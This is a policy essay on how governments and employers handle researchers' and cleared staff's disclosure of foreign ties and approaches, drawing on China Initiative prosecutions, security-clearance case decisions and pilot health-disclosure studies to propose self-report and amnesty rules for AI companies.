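Xiao-Jiang Li studied Huntington's disease at Emory University in Atlanta. Emory dismissed him and his wife, also a scientist there, in May 2019, saying they had not fully disclosed their foreign funding or the extent of their work for Chinese institutions. Li replied that he had told Emory about his research in China every year since 2012. Both statements could be true, if he had reported that he worked in China but not how much he worked there or who paid. A year later he pleaded guilty to a tax charge, filing a false return that left out his Chinese income (ASBMB Today, *Ex-Emory neuroscientist pleads guilty; fired Cleveland Clinic geneticist arrested*). He received a year's probation.

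**Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, had a part-time post at a Chinese university. Prosecutors said he had hidden it to get around a rule restricting NASA funding for work with China. The law firm Cohen Seglias writes in *DOJ Drops China Initiative, Acknowledging Civil Rights Concerns* that Hu had declared the post on the required paperwork and listed it on his website. He spent more than a year under house arrest, and the university dismissed him when he could not renew his work authorisation. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him. The university later rehired him, according to Scientific American's *The Controversial China Initiative Is Ending, and Researchers Are Relieved*.

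Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), left several Chinese affiliations off an application to the Department of Energy in 2017. Police arrested him in January 2021. A year later an official at the department told prosecutors that it had not required him to list any of them, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*, and prosecutors dropped the case within two weeks. They had also accused him of hiding $19 million in funding that came from a university in Shenzhen. MIT said the money had gone to the institute, not to Chen, and it paid for his defence, as Times Higher Education's *MIT funds defence of scientist accused of undisclosed China ties* (2021) reported. He kept his job, but his postdoctoral researchers had moved to other groups.

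Feng Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, did not tell his university about a position at Fuzhou University. Prosecutors said he had gone to work there while telling Kansas he was in Europe. His lawyers said prosecutors exaggerated the relationship, and that the FBI had heard about it from a visiting scholar who was trying to extort Tao. A jury convicted him on four counts in April 2022. The judge threw out three that September, according to The Scientist's *Department of Justice Ends Controversial China Initiative*. The fourth concerned a false statement on a form he had given the university. In July 2024, after he had lost his job, an appeals court overturned that conviction because prosecutors had not shown that the statement could have affected any federal funding decision.

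Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had spoken openly about his work in China. But when Defense Department investigators asked him in 2018 about the Thousand Talents Plan, he said that nobody had ever invited him to join. In fact he had joined in about 2012 and been paid for it, though his contract had since ended. Harvard later relied on his account when it answered questions from NIH. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of making false statements and of tax offences. He was sentenced to two days already served, followed by six months of home confinement. Harvard did not pay for his defence, and he sued it without success.

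The convictions of Lieber and Li, which stood, were based on false answers to investigators and hidden income. Hu had told someone earlier, which helped him in court but did not prevent his arrest or save his job in the meantime. How much a scientist lost while the case was pending depended on the employer. MIT supported Chen, while the Cleveland Clinic dismissed the geneticist Qing Wang immediately after his arrest. Wang's lawyer said Wang had disclosed the affiliation in question, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2021.

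Scientists also disagreed with their employers about what they had disclosed because the information was scattered across different offices. A professor might mention a Chinese post in an annual report to the department, leave it off a conflict-of-interest form because the form seemed to cover only companies, and assume that the grants office knew. The staff who handled conflicts of interest and grants could then truthfully say they had not been told.

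### The amnesty for academics

In January 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Justice Department officials were considering an amnesty for academics who disclosed past foreign funding. They had discussed it for months and circulated a draft. John Demers, the Trump appointee who ran the China Initiative, was among those involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP warns DOJ not to provide 'amnesty' to researchers*.

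The department did not publish the draft. Under the brief terms that were reported, academics could disclose past foreign funding "without fear of punishment for their disclosures". Officials hoped to learn how much foreign money was supporting US research and to free FBI agents to focus on the people they considered most dangerous. Both aims would make sense for an AI company whose employees have many undeclared ties.

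The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology supported the plan. Its public affairs director argued that it would let scientists correct honest mistakes and help remove bad actors (Corb, 2021, *ASBMB supports amnesty for academics to disclose foreign funding*).

Eight Republican senators opposed the Justice Department's proposed amnesty in a letter to the attorney general on 5 May 2021 (Rubio, Cornyn and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that the department planned to start within weeks but had not consulted Congress, or properly consulted the inspectors general who investigate grant fraud. They worried about the effect on pending prosecutions and the signal to researchers who might be considering hiding a foreign tie. Senate sources told The Washington Times (2021) that the dispute also threatened Republican support for a bill that would have given the NSF $100 billion.

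The point about pending cases was serious, because an amnesty would have forgiven some scientists for the same omissions that others were about to stand trial for. The worry about future researchers was weaker, because an amnesty for past omissions need not cover new ones. Rubio and colleagues also described the beneficiaries as people who had broken the law to steal research, but the reported plan covered undisclosed funding, not theft. The only researcher they named was Gang Chen, whose case collapsed eight months later.

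The department declined to comment on the letter and never launched the programme. It does not appear to have explained why.

Even if the amnesty had gone ahead, it would have protected scientists only from prosecution by the Justice Department, which was the smaller risk. Nothing in the reported terms would have stopped NIH from withholding their grants or universities from dismissing them.

### Correcting old forms since 2022

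The government adopted a weaker version of the idea. In January 2022 the White House issued guidance telling research agencies to create simple ways to correct past disclosures, with stated timeframes, and to "strongly encourage" researchers to use them. Agencies were to consider self-disclosure when deciding on a penalty, and to publicise cases in which they had done so. They were also to avoid applying new rules retroactively in ways that would unnecessarily harm researchers they already funded.

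Matthew Olsen, Demers's successor, ended the China Initiative the next month. In his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022), he said that voluntarily correcting past omissions and settling any related administrative inquiry would "counsel against a criminal prosecution". That gave scientists a reason to come forward, but no guarantee. The White House guidance likewise states that it creates no rights for anyone. A scientist who corrected a form would still have to trust the discretion of an agency, a prosecutor and an employer.

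Since then the government has put more of the legal risk on individuals. Applicants now certify personally that their disclosures are accurate and complete. *Federal Policies on Research Security and the Shifting Balance of Legal Liability* (2026), a review for university research administrators, describes how they must also acknowledge their own liability for false statements. Clearer forms reduce honest mistakes, but they also make it harder for an applicant to explain an omission as one.

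The Justice Department has also begun several investigations of universities under the False Claims Act, a civil law against defrauding the government, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ Revives China Initiative Tactics Investigating Academic Researchers by Targeting Universities* (2025). The department finds researchers by searching journal articles for US grants and co-authors based in China. A university that may have to pay for a professor's old omission has a financial reason to distance itself from the professor.

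In 2025 the House passed the SAFE Research Act, proposed in Moolenaar (2025), *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*, which would have required scientists to list five years of travel, conferences, gifts and collaborators in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2022 guidance had told agencies not to ask for most gifts, honoraria or completed research support. A scientist who had correctly left out a small Chinese gift in 2022 would have had to declare it in 2026, and the agency could have treated it as a risk when awarding grants.

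The bill would also have barred funding for scientists with ties to listed foreign organisations in the previous five years. The Asian American Scholar Forum objected that this would punish people for activities that had once been allowed or even encouraged (AASF, 2025). The bill partly addressed this objection by exempting ties that ended within 90 days of its becoming law. But it also counted the ties of recent co-authors, such as a post at a Chinese university, which the scientist had no power to end.

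Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence bill for 2026, the American Institute of Physics reported. In June 2026 the act's sponsor, John Moolenaar, offered a related proposal as an amendment to the 2027 bill, according to NAICU's *Washington Update*.

### Fear and departures

Several surveys found widespread fear among scientists of Chinese descent. In 2021 the Committee of 100, a Chinese American advocacy organisation, sponsored a survey of nearly 2,000 scientists at US universities. Half of the ethnically Chinese respondents were afraid or anxious that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12% of the others. In an American Physical Society survey of its members, published that December, nearly 20% of respondents had withdrawn from international collaborations because of research-security policies. More than three-quarters of those said they had done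 so by choice.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track posts for a 2023 article, *Caught in the crossfire*. Of those surveyed, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the United States.

People who were worried about investigations were probably more likely to answer these surveys, so the percentages may be too high for the whole population. Many who thought about leaving may also never have left. Xie and colleagues therefore tracked changes in the addresses scientists listed on their papers, and found that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were moving from the United States to China. But the trend had begun before 2018, and China was offering better salaries and laboratories in the same years.

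Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues used publications to compare US scientists who had worked with researchers in China before the NIH inquiries with those who had worked with researchers in other countries. After the inquiries began, the work of scientists with collaborators in China did worse, especially as measured by citations. The pandemic made it unusually hard to work with China in 2020 and 2021, so the inquiries may not explain the whole difference.

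For a company, the most useful finding is that some physicists told the American Physical Society they had stopped writing recommendation letters for students applying for jobs in China, though no rule required them to stop. Staff who don't know which ties will cause trouble may hide harmless ones or give up valuable ones.

### Was there anything to find?

The government had evidence of real concealment. NIH found at least one serious disclosure violation in 86% of the cases it took up with employers. Song Guo Zheng, an immunologist at Ohio State University, pleaded guilty to hiding Chinese support from NIH and was sentenced to more than three years in prison. The NSF's inspector general, Allison Lerner, told Congress in 2021 that tips had overwhelmed her investigators, and gave examples of researchers who had tried to evade questions. She argued that undisclosed funding lets scientists take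 money for time someone else is already paying for, which is unfair to other applicants whether or not a foreign state gains anything. When the China Initiative ended, the Heritage Foundation (2022) defended its record.

Critics mostly disputed what the concealment meant. NIH uses "serious violation" to mean that a scientist failed to disclose a grant, award, patent or financial interest, whether or not any secret reached China. By NIH's figures, 78% of the scientists its own staff identified were Asian. NIH attributes this to China's recruiting efforts, but it would also have found more omissions wherever it looked hardest. Critics also argued that the process was unfair to the innocent. Randy Katz, then head of research at the University of California, Berkeley, told lawmakers that a researcher he believed had done nothing wrong agreed not to apply for funding for a time to avoid angering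 an agency.

Many scientists had concealed information, and some had lied about it. But an omission was weak evidence of espionage, because people leave foreign posts off forms for many reasons, including unclear questions and fear. Treating every omission as a sign of disloyalty gave other scientists a reason not to disclose. Olsen denied that bias had driven the prosecutions, but he accepted that lost trust could harm national security by alienating the communities that China targets.

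### Rules for a company that starts to ask

An AI company should begin by listing which past affiliations it has never asked staff to disclose. If its hiring forms before 2026 did not mention unpaid foreign posts, it should tell staff this and state that nobody broke a rule by leaving one out. Chen's case might never have gone to court if prosecutors had first asked the Energy Department what its form required.

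New questions should be precise. Covington's *Steps for Universities as DOJ Shifts Foreign Influence Policy* (2022) advised universities to give every researcher a questionnaire about specific matters, such as talent programmes, foreign affiliations and the amount of funding. An engineer with a grandmother in Chengdu might not know whether to mention her if asked, "Do you have any foreign relationships?" It is easier to answer honestly when the question is "Since January 2021, have you held a paid or unpaid post at a university, company or government body outside this country?" Asking everyone the same questions, whatever their nationality, is fairer and reduces the risk under discrimination law.

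The company should then offer a one-time amnesty for old cases, with a fixed correction window in which employees can add to or correct earlier answers without being penalised for having left something out. Ninety days would give people time to find old contracts and take advice. After the window closes, a late correction should still count in the employee's favour, though the company can promise less.

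The amnesty window should cover an employee who earlier answered "no" to a clear question when the truth was "yes", if the tie itself was allowed at the time and the employee now gives a full account. A foreign officer can use the false answer to threaten the employee, so the company has a particular interest in hearing from such people, even though many managers would exclude them as liars. If the company passed the answer on to the government, the employee needs independent legal advice before correcting it, because the company cannot forgive a false statement to a federal agency.

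A questionnaire can also turn an omission into a lie, if an employee who never mentioned a foreign post denies it on the form. Employees should therefore answer in writing, with time to check, and be able to reply "I'm not sure" and explain. A surprise interview is a poor way to first ask about something that happened six years ago.

Employees should send all answers to one office, which gives them a dated copy and passes the information to any other office that needs it. Disclosure to that office counts as disclosure to the company. A dispute like the one between Li and Emory would then depend on what the dated copy contained rather than on which department should have known.

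The company should judge past conduct by the rules in force when it happened. Three hypothetical engineers show how this would work:

- The first held an unpaid visiting post in Beijing until 2021, before joining the company, and no form ever asked about it. The company should record it and take no disciplinary action.
- The second advises a foreign start-up under a contract that the company's old policy allowed. The company can require the engineer to end the contract within 90 days, but should not punish the earlier work.
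- The third has been paid by a foreign institute since joining, although the policy clearly required permission. The correction window covers the failure to declare the payments. If the work was done for a foreign state, the committee should judge it under the rules for partial compliance.

A company could reasonably worry that a spy will declare a harmless post during the disclosure window to appear honest. It should check a sample of answers against public sources such as published papers, as NIH did, and withdraw protection from anyone who deliberately leaves out something important. But when a check finds a discrepancy, the reviewer should first ask the employee to explain it. Wang's lawyer said Wang had already disclosed the affiliation, and his employer could have checked that claim before dismissing him.

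## How security-clearance officials weigh a self-report

The US government uses written rules to judge people who disclose foreign contacts, and it publishes many of the resulting decisions. The rules apply to anyone who needs a security clearance (official permission to see classified information), including the staff of private contractors. Most of the rules are in two directives from the Director of National Intelligence, both in force since June 2017. Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) lists what clearance holders must report, and SEAD 4 sets out how officials decide whether to trust them.

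### What clearance holders must report

SEAD 3, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent (2017), requires clearance holders to report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service. They must also report close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and any attempt to get classified or legally protected information from them by "elicitation, exploitation, blackmail, coercion, or enticement". Elicitation means drawing information out of someone in seemingly ordinary conversation. Clearance holders should report as soon as possible, and those who don't may lose their clearance.

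The duty to report still depends on recognising an approach. ODNI's leaflet *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees* says that people need not ask everyone they meet at a conference about their citizenship, and that a single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners is not normally reportable. Such contact becomes reportable if they believe someone is after sensitive information. An engineer asked to write an article on public AI policy might not believe that until the third assignment.

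Clearance holders must also report colleagues who show signs such as unexplained wealth, heavy debt or an unwillingness to follow security rules. A company that copied this rule would discourage engineers from confiding in a friend at work, who is often the first person they tell.

### How disclosure counts in a person's favour

SEAD 4, reprinted in the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017), has 13 guidelines on subjects such as foreign influence, debt and alcohol. Each lists facts that raise doubts about a person and mitigating conditions, which officials may count in the person's favour. Three of these conditions bear directly on foreign approaches:

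- Under Guideline B, on foreign influence, it helps if the person "has promptly complied with existing agency requirements" to report contacts, requests or threats from abroad.
- Under Guideline E, on personal conduct, it helps to have made "prompt, good-faith efforts" to correct an omission or a lie "before being confronted with the facts".
- Guideline E also gives credit for "positive steps to reduce or eliminate vulnerability to exploitation, manipulation, or duress".

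These conditions are much less useful to someone who has already handed something over. Under the guideline on protected information, prompt reporting counts only if the breach was inadvertent, nothing suggests that the information was compromised, and there is no pattern of breaches. The guideline on criminal conduct treats pressure as a mitigating factor only if the pressure has ended. An engineer whose parents are still within reach of the state that threatened them could not meet that condition.

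Officials weigh everything together in what SEAD 4 calls the "whole-person concept". They consider nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, whether the person understood what they were doing, their motive, and the risk of coercion. For someone who already has a clearance, they also consider whether the person reported the matter voluntarily and answered questions truthfully and completely. They don't use a points system, and a single serious concern can be enough for a refusal.

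Suppose the engineer who wrote two paid articles for a fake consultancy held a clearance. Paid work for an organisation that publishes on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology is a listed concern, and so is failing to report outside work. In the engineer's favour, the articles used public sources, the client hid its identity, and the engineer stopped and came forward before anyone asked. An official could let the engineer keep the clearance with a warning, impose conditions on it, or revoke it. Two careful officials might disagree, and the engineer could not know the result when reporting.

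### Why this is not immunity

Meeting a mitigating condition counts in a clearance holder's favour but does not guarantee the outcome, whereas a pilot who meets the aviation regulator's conditions for a waiver can count on receiving it. Under SEAD 4, "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security", and the directive gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government.

SEAD 3 also does not limit what the government can do with a report. Agencies are to share relevant reports with counterintelligence and law enforcement officials as appropriate. When pilots report to NASA, by contrast, it withholds most of their names from the regulator. ODNI's leaflet warns that a self-report "could require further investigation and adjudication", through the same process used when investigators discover a problem themselves. People who then lose their clearance can appeal.

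### A consultant who reported the next day

In June 2010 the FBI arrested ten agents working for Russia in the United States. Two days later a consultant at a defence contractor learned from the news that one of them had worked for a friend's travel agency. He found a photograph online and recognised a man he had met three times, most recently while watching a World Cup match that week. He told his company's security officer the next day.

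The security officer took a written statement and advised him to avoid his Russian friends while investigators looked into it. Five or six weeks later, FBI agents interviewed him for half an hour in a coffee shop and, by his account, told him his friends were "clean". But in October 2012 the Defense Department formally challenged his clearance, citing the three meetings, his Russian friends, and a 2002 trip to Russia that he had declared on his original application.

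In *ISCR Case No. 11-14872* (Metz, 2013), the administrative judge let the consultant keep his clearance. The judge found that the government had not made its case, and that if it had, the consultant's prompt report would have counted in his favour. That report had also started the investigation. The consultant waited two years and nine months for a decision and had a lawyer at the hearing. Under a no-fault rule, a company would have closed the matter after the interview in the coffee shop.

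### When the weakness remained

A younger contractor employee also reported quickly but lost his case. In about January 2019, a stranger posing as a woman online persuaded him to expose himself on a video call, recorded it, and threatened to send an image to his family and colleagues. He sent $1,000 over two days, then refused to pay more and blocked the blackmailer. He told his security officer the next month. His employer recorded the incident and took no further action against him. His family also found out.

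In August 2022, the judge in *ISCR Case No. 20-03120* denied him a clearance (Dorsey, 2022). The judge saw no evidence that he had stopped making such calls with strangers, so could not conclude that nobody would blackmail him again. His dating contacts with foreign nationals, including several from China, also counted against him. He had chosen a decision on paper instead of a hearing, had no lawyer, and did not respond to the government's written case, so his report may have helped him less than it could have. For cleared staff at an AI company, the case shows the limit of the employer's promise, because the government denied this man a clearance even though his employer had let the matter rest.

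In another case, a retired serviceman told the government in 2019 that he had been sending money to women abroad. One was a former lover, and a judge later put the total at about $67,000. He also told an investigator that he might be open to blackmail because he did not want his wife to find out. The judge granted his clearance in June 2024, but an appeal board reversed that decision three months later in the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *ISCR Case No. 22-01002* (2024).

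The board objected that he was still hiding the affair and much about the other relationships from his wife, which anyone who found out could use to pressure him. It did not find that the women posed a heightened foreign risk. His frank answer to the investigator became evidence against him. He told the board that his wife now knew everything, but it could not consider new evidence on appeal.

Once an employee has told their employer a secret, a foreign officer can no longer threaten to reveal it to the employer, but may still have other ways to pressure the employee. The company should therefore ask whether the officer could use anything else against them, and offer help with it, such as a counsellor or a lawyer. Punishing an employee for a marital secret they had volunteered would be harsh, and others would soon learn to leave such secrets out of their reports.

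### Answers that came only after confrontation

In December 2021 an applicant for a job with an Energy Department contractor stated on the standard security questionnaire that he had no close foreign contacts and had not sponsored anyone's visa. In fact he was engaged to a foreign citizen and had sponsored her visa, which the government issued the following month. In June 2022 he again told the department that he had no other close foreign contacts. He married his fiancée at about that time and did not admit it until October 2023, when the department confronted him after its counterintelligence staff had found the visa record.

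He then went to the other extreme and listed more than 40 foreign contacts from a messaging app, many of whom he said he did not know. Quintana (2024), in *Case No. PSH-25-0011*, refused him a clearance. She accepted that he might not have needed to report most of these contacts, but he had left out so much else, including two jobs and 12 overdue debts, that she could not rely on his word. She gave him no credit for correcting the record or for prompt reporting, because he had disclosed the marriage only after officials raised it.

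One of his explanations was that the government already had the visa paperwork. Professors made the same mistake when they assumed that one university office knew what they had told another. Hiding the marriage probably did him more harm than the marriage itself would have, since ODNI tells staff that a foreign spouse they have already declared should not affect their job.

The department had also listed the citizenship of the man's mother, who came from a country it considers sensitive, as a concern in itself. Quintana rejected this because the department had not explained how contact with her created a heightened risk. A company could likewise require a specific reason before acting on a relative's nationality.

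### Briefings, debriefings and admissions

Intelligence agencies publish little about how they treat officers who report an approach, so the general rules for cleared staff are the best guide to American practice. ODNI's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a staff briefing, warns travellers that a foreign service may pitch to them directly, arrange for them to meet someone with shared interests at a conference, or question them at an airport. Clearance holders submit an itinerary before a private trip abroad and afterwards report any unplanned contacts or suspicious incidents. If someone has tried to get secrets from them, they report the dates, names, method of contact, information sought and current status of the matter.

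ODNI presents prompt reporting as a way to get "the necessary attention and support before the situation escalates". But its staff briefing does not mention what happens to a person's clearance after they report, which is probably what a frightened employee most wants to know.

British practice is harder to judge from outside because Britain, unlike the U.S. Defense Department, does not appear to publish reasoned decisions about individuals. Through its "Think Before You Link" campaign, the government does tell staff to report suspicious online profiles to their security manager.

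Admissions during vetting, the checks on a person's background and conduct, can harm the person who makes them. An Iraqi-born linguist who had been injured while serving with US Marines took a Defense Department polygraph test in January 2017. When the examiner confronted him with anomalies, he disclosed that about a year earlier he had overheard colleagues discussing a planned operation against terrorists. He had phoned his uncle, an Iraqi Army soldier, and warned him to stay away from the place.

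The government suspended his clearance that year. At the hearing it used what he had told the polygraph examiner but did not offer the test results as evidence. He now claimed that the information had already been public. Judge Tuider, in *ISCR Case No. 17-01293*, did not believe him and denied the clearance, partly because he had also tried to manipulate the test. None of the mitigating conditions for mishandling information applied, because he had made the call on purpose. Tuider accepted that the man's family in Iraq was not a sufficient reason to refuse him.

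A company that periodically interviews staff about security should tell them beforehand whether an admission in the interview counts as a self-report. An employee who discloses something in answer to a general question has still told the company something it didn't know. The case for counting an admission as a self-report is weaker if the employee speaks up only after the interviewer produces a bank record.

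### Who still keeps quiet

Some clearance holders stay silent even when they know the rules and have promised to report. In a case before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, a man had paid a blackmailer after exchanging messages with someone on an adult website. When an investigator confronted him about his overseas wire transfers in April 2023, he admitted what had happened and promised to tell his employer. He had not done so by February 2024, and did so only after his clearance hearing in September 2024. He had not told his wife either. Because the government already knew, staying silent at work could no longer protect his clearance, so embarrassment may explain his silence better than fear of punishment.

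*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a larger study from a Defense Department research centre, examined 67 Americans whose espionage-related offences began between 1990 and 2015. Foreign intelligence services recruited about 16 of them (24%), and friends or relatives recruited about 11 (16%). The other 60% volunteered, most commonly by contacting a foreign embassy.

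A rule about reporting approaches would do little to stop someone from volunteering to spy, though an amnesty might still persuade a volunteer to come forward afterward. The study covers only offenders known from public sources, so it leaves out undetected spies and people who reported an approach and refused it. It therefore cannot show what share of targets don't report an approach.

Nobody appears to have published a figure for how often a self-report ends in the loss of a clearance, either. Individual decisions can't provide one, because a case normally reaches a judge only after officials have moved to refuse or revoke the clearance. If a security officer files a report and nobody objects, there is no decision to publish. Clearance holders who use these cases to estimate their own chances will therefore see far more trouble than the average person who self-reports faces. The government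 could correct this by publishing totals, and a company that wants staff to believe its promise has the same reason to publish its own.

### What a company can copy

| Government practice | Can a private company copy it? |
|---|---|
| Written criteria | Yes, and it can go further by promising fixed results in minor cases |
| Independent hearing | Largely, if it gives an outsider power to decide |
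| Published decisions | In part, because colleagues could identify people from the details |
| Visa records and intelligence files | No, unless the government shares them |
| Interviews with the employee's outside contacts | Only if they agree |
| Polygraph tests | Rarely, because US law bars most private employers from requiring them |
| Criminal penalties for lying | No, but it can withdraw protection from a liar |

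An independent hearing is worth copying because security staff can be wrong. In October 2020 a security officer reported that a retired military officer, then acting head of a foreign-owned aerospace company's US subsidiary, had tried to obtain classified information without permission. The security officer worked for a rival subsidiary of the same group, and relations between the two subsidiaries were hostile. The judge in *ISCR Case No. 23-01442* (Foreman, 2025) heard the executive and a witness by video, but the security officer declined to testify. The judge found that the executive had refuted the allegation and let him keep his clearance.

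The decision came almost five years after the accusation. A company committee should be able to decide within weeks, since it has far fewer cases. It should also let an accused employee see the allegation and call witnesses, and give less weight to an accuser who will not answer questions.

Investigative powers are harder for a company to replace. FBI agents could question the consultant's Russian friends and tell him that he could see them again. A company's security team can check its own access logs and look for a fake consultancy online, but it usually cannot establish whether a friend abroad works for an intelligence service. If it has to assume the worst whenever it cannot find out, staff with foreign friends will suffer because the company lacks the means to investigate.

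A company should not copy the security-clearance rule that every doubt counts against the individual. The rule is defensible for state secrets because nobody has a right to see them. If it also decided whether a reporter kept their job, the promise of protection would fail whenever the facts were unclear. The company can be more cautious about access than about employment, but it should require evidence, not just doubt, before it denies someone the protection it promised.

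## What happens to the reporter's job and access

A company can easily keep a threatened engineer in her job, but promising that her access will stay the same is much harder. If foreign officials have told her that her father will lose his pension unless she sends them documents, she may be honest and still be more likely than her colleagues to copy something she shouldn't. If the company doesn't change her access and she gives in, it will have to explain why it ignored the warning.

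But researchers need access for most of their work. Someone who can't open the current model can't run experiments on it, and often can't read the results or attend the meetings about them. After six months without access, even on full pay, that person would have little to show a promotion committee or another employer. A promise that covers only employment won't reassure an engineer who expects this.

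Access is also partly outside the company's control, so the company can promise only what it will do itself. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two of its models to any foreign person (anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected person such as a refugee), even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide. Its own foreign-person employees lost access too, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

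### What the draft industry standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a non-profit task force's draft standard for AI companies that want to withstand the most capable state attackers. It assigns every post to one of five sensitivity levels. Staff from the third level up agree to report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside work, and those from the fourth level up also give notice of travel. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it.

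Under the draft, companies should also suspend access "when risk indicators emerge" and screen people again after certain events. A threat from a foreign state is a risk indicator in the ordinary sense. For suspensions, the draft cites a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers both people who intend harm and people an adversary will use to cause it. An engineer under threat could fit the second description without having done anything wrong. A security team could therefore conclude that she must report the threat and that the team must then cut off her access.

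The draft's personnel rules do not say how a company should treat someone who reports. They leave trigger thresholds and the criteria for judging people to a companion document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework, so any protection for employees who report would have to come from that document or from the company. A company that adopts the standard should add a rule that a self-report leads to a review of the employee's access, and that suspension follows only if the review finds a specific reason for it.

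More companies will probably have to write such rules. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists vetting designed for sensitive AI work among the field's priorities, although the experts consulted did not rank it among the ten most important.

### When automatic removal makes a company less safe

The threat exists whether or not the engineer reports it. If the company removes access from everyone who reports, it protects itself only against the people who were honest, because those who kept quiet still have access.

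Suppose foreign officials threaten ten engineers. If the company automatically removes anyone who reports a threat, two report and eight stay silent with full access. If it lets those who report keep working under supervision, seven report and three stay silent. Supervision is then safer as long as each supervised engineer poses less than about 71% of the risk that a silent one does.

In general, supervision is safer than automatic removal when s/h < (b − a)/b, where s is the risk from a supervised reporter, h is the risk from a silent employee, a is the share who report under automatic removal and b is the share who report under supervision. If supervision raises reporting from two in ten to three in ten, the limit on s/h falls from 71% to 33%.

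These figures are invented, and nobody appears to have measured how AI staff who have been threatened would respond to either rule. The closest evidence comes from pilots, who can lose the right to fly if they are honest with a doctor about their health.

### What pilots hide to keep flying

American pilots must disclose their health conditions and medication to get the medical certificate required for most kinds of flying. In *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, 56% of 3,765 US pilots reported avoiding health care because they feared losing their flying status. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a study in which the figure was 66% among civilians paid to fly and 44% among those who were not. The gap is what one would expect if people hide more when their living depends on it, though paid pilots also differ from hobbyists in other ways.

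Withholding information from an examiner is more like hiding a foreign approach than "avoidance" in general, which includes informally consulting a friend who is a doctor. In a survey led by William Hoffman of the University of North Dakota, 26.8% of pilots had misrepresented or withheld information and 7% had not reported a prescription medicine, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*. Among the military pilots in *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots*, 42.5% had withheld information at a screening, and about a third had flown with a new symptom that they thought a doctor should see.

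Pilots chose whether to answer these surveys, and those with something to hide may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true rates were half as high, the system would still miss a great deal.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, a survey of 1,220 pilots, found that 28.3% did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed no effect on their career, 54.0% said they would be willing to report symptoms. The remaining 46% did not necessarily refuse, since many may have had no symptoms to consider. Saying yes in a survey is also easier than making the report. Still, a guarantee covering the whole career appealed to many pilots, and an AI company that promises only continued employment offers much less.

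Very few pilots who disclose a health problem permanently lose their certificate. The FAA says it ultimately denies about 0.1% of applicants who disclose health issues, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Gives AMEs More Authority on Mental Health Medical Renewals*. Pilots may overestimate this risk, but they can lose months of flying while waiting for a favourable decision. The *Mental Health in Aviation Act One Pager* from Senator Hoeven's office attributes a large backlog to the FAA's shortage of psychiatric staff, and says the process can sideline people with minor or well-managed conditions. The surveys don't separate fear of a long wait from fear of permanent loss. The 0.1% figure also excludes pilots who never disclosed, some of whom may have had more serious conditions.

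There is a safety case for grounding some pilots. In late 2023 an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot was charged with trying to disable a jet's engines in flight, and told police he was having a nervous breakdown, according to Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health issues* (2026). People can also misjudge their own condition. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of earlier research, reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. An engineer who is certain she would never give in to a threat against her parents may also misjudge herself, so the company can't rely on her assurance alone.

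The recent American reforms are mostly meant to make disclosure less disruptive for pilots. Since 29 July 2026, once the FAA has approved a pilot with anxiety, depression or a related condition, a medical examiner can handle the renewals, but must send the case back to the agency if new symptoms appear. Ryan writes that the FAA also stopped requiring a chief pilot's report for most antidepressant applications, so many pilots no longer need to involve a boss. In October officials described plans to reduce the backlog and simplify the rules for some conditions (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Outlines Plans to Streamline Pilot Medical Certification*).

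Congress has also moved toward encouraging disclosure. In September 2025, the House passed a bill that would give the FAA two years to rewrite its rules to encourage pilots to disclose voluntarily (AOPA, *House passes pilot mental health bill*). The Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act a year later (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). It is too early to know whether any of this has led more pilots to disclose.

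An AI company could copy two of the changes right away by setting a time limit on its own reviews and keeping the employee's manager out of the decision about access.

### How nuclear units separate a pause from removal

The US armed forces have a Personnel Reliability Program for people who work with nuclear weapons. A certifying official, often the unit's commander, decides whether each person is dependable enough for the work. Everyone in the programme has to report any problems of their own that might affect their dependability.

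The official can respond to a problem by suspending or decertifying the person. Suspension takes the person off nuclear duties immediately while the official investigates, and the person returns if the concern is resolved. Decertification removes the person from the programme, and they must be approved again to return. Under Defense Department policy, losing certification is neither a punishment nor grounds for discipline. The Energy Department has a similar programme for civilian nuclear staff. Under its regulations, temporary removal is an interim precaution and is not in itself a reason to cut someone's pay or benefits.

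With two separate procedures, a worried official can act immediately without deciding anything about the person's future. A company needs the same separation. If revoking access is the only option, a cautious security officer will take it, and restoring access later will look like admitting a mistake.

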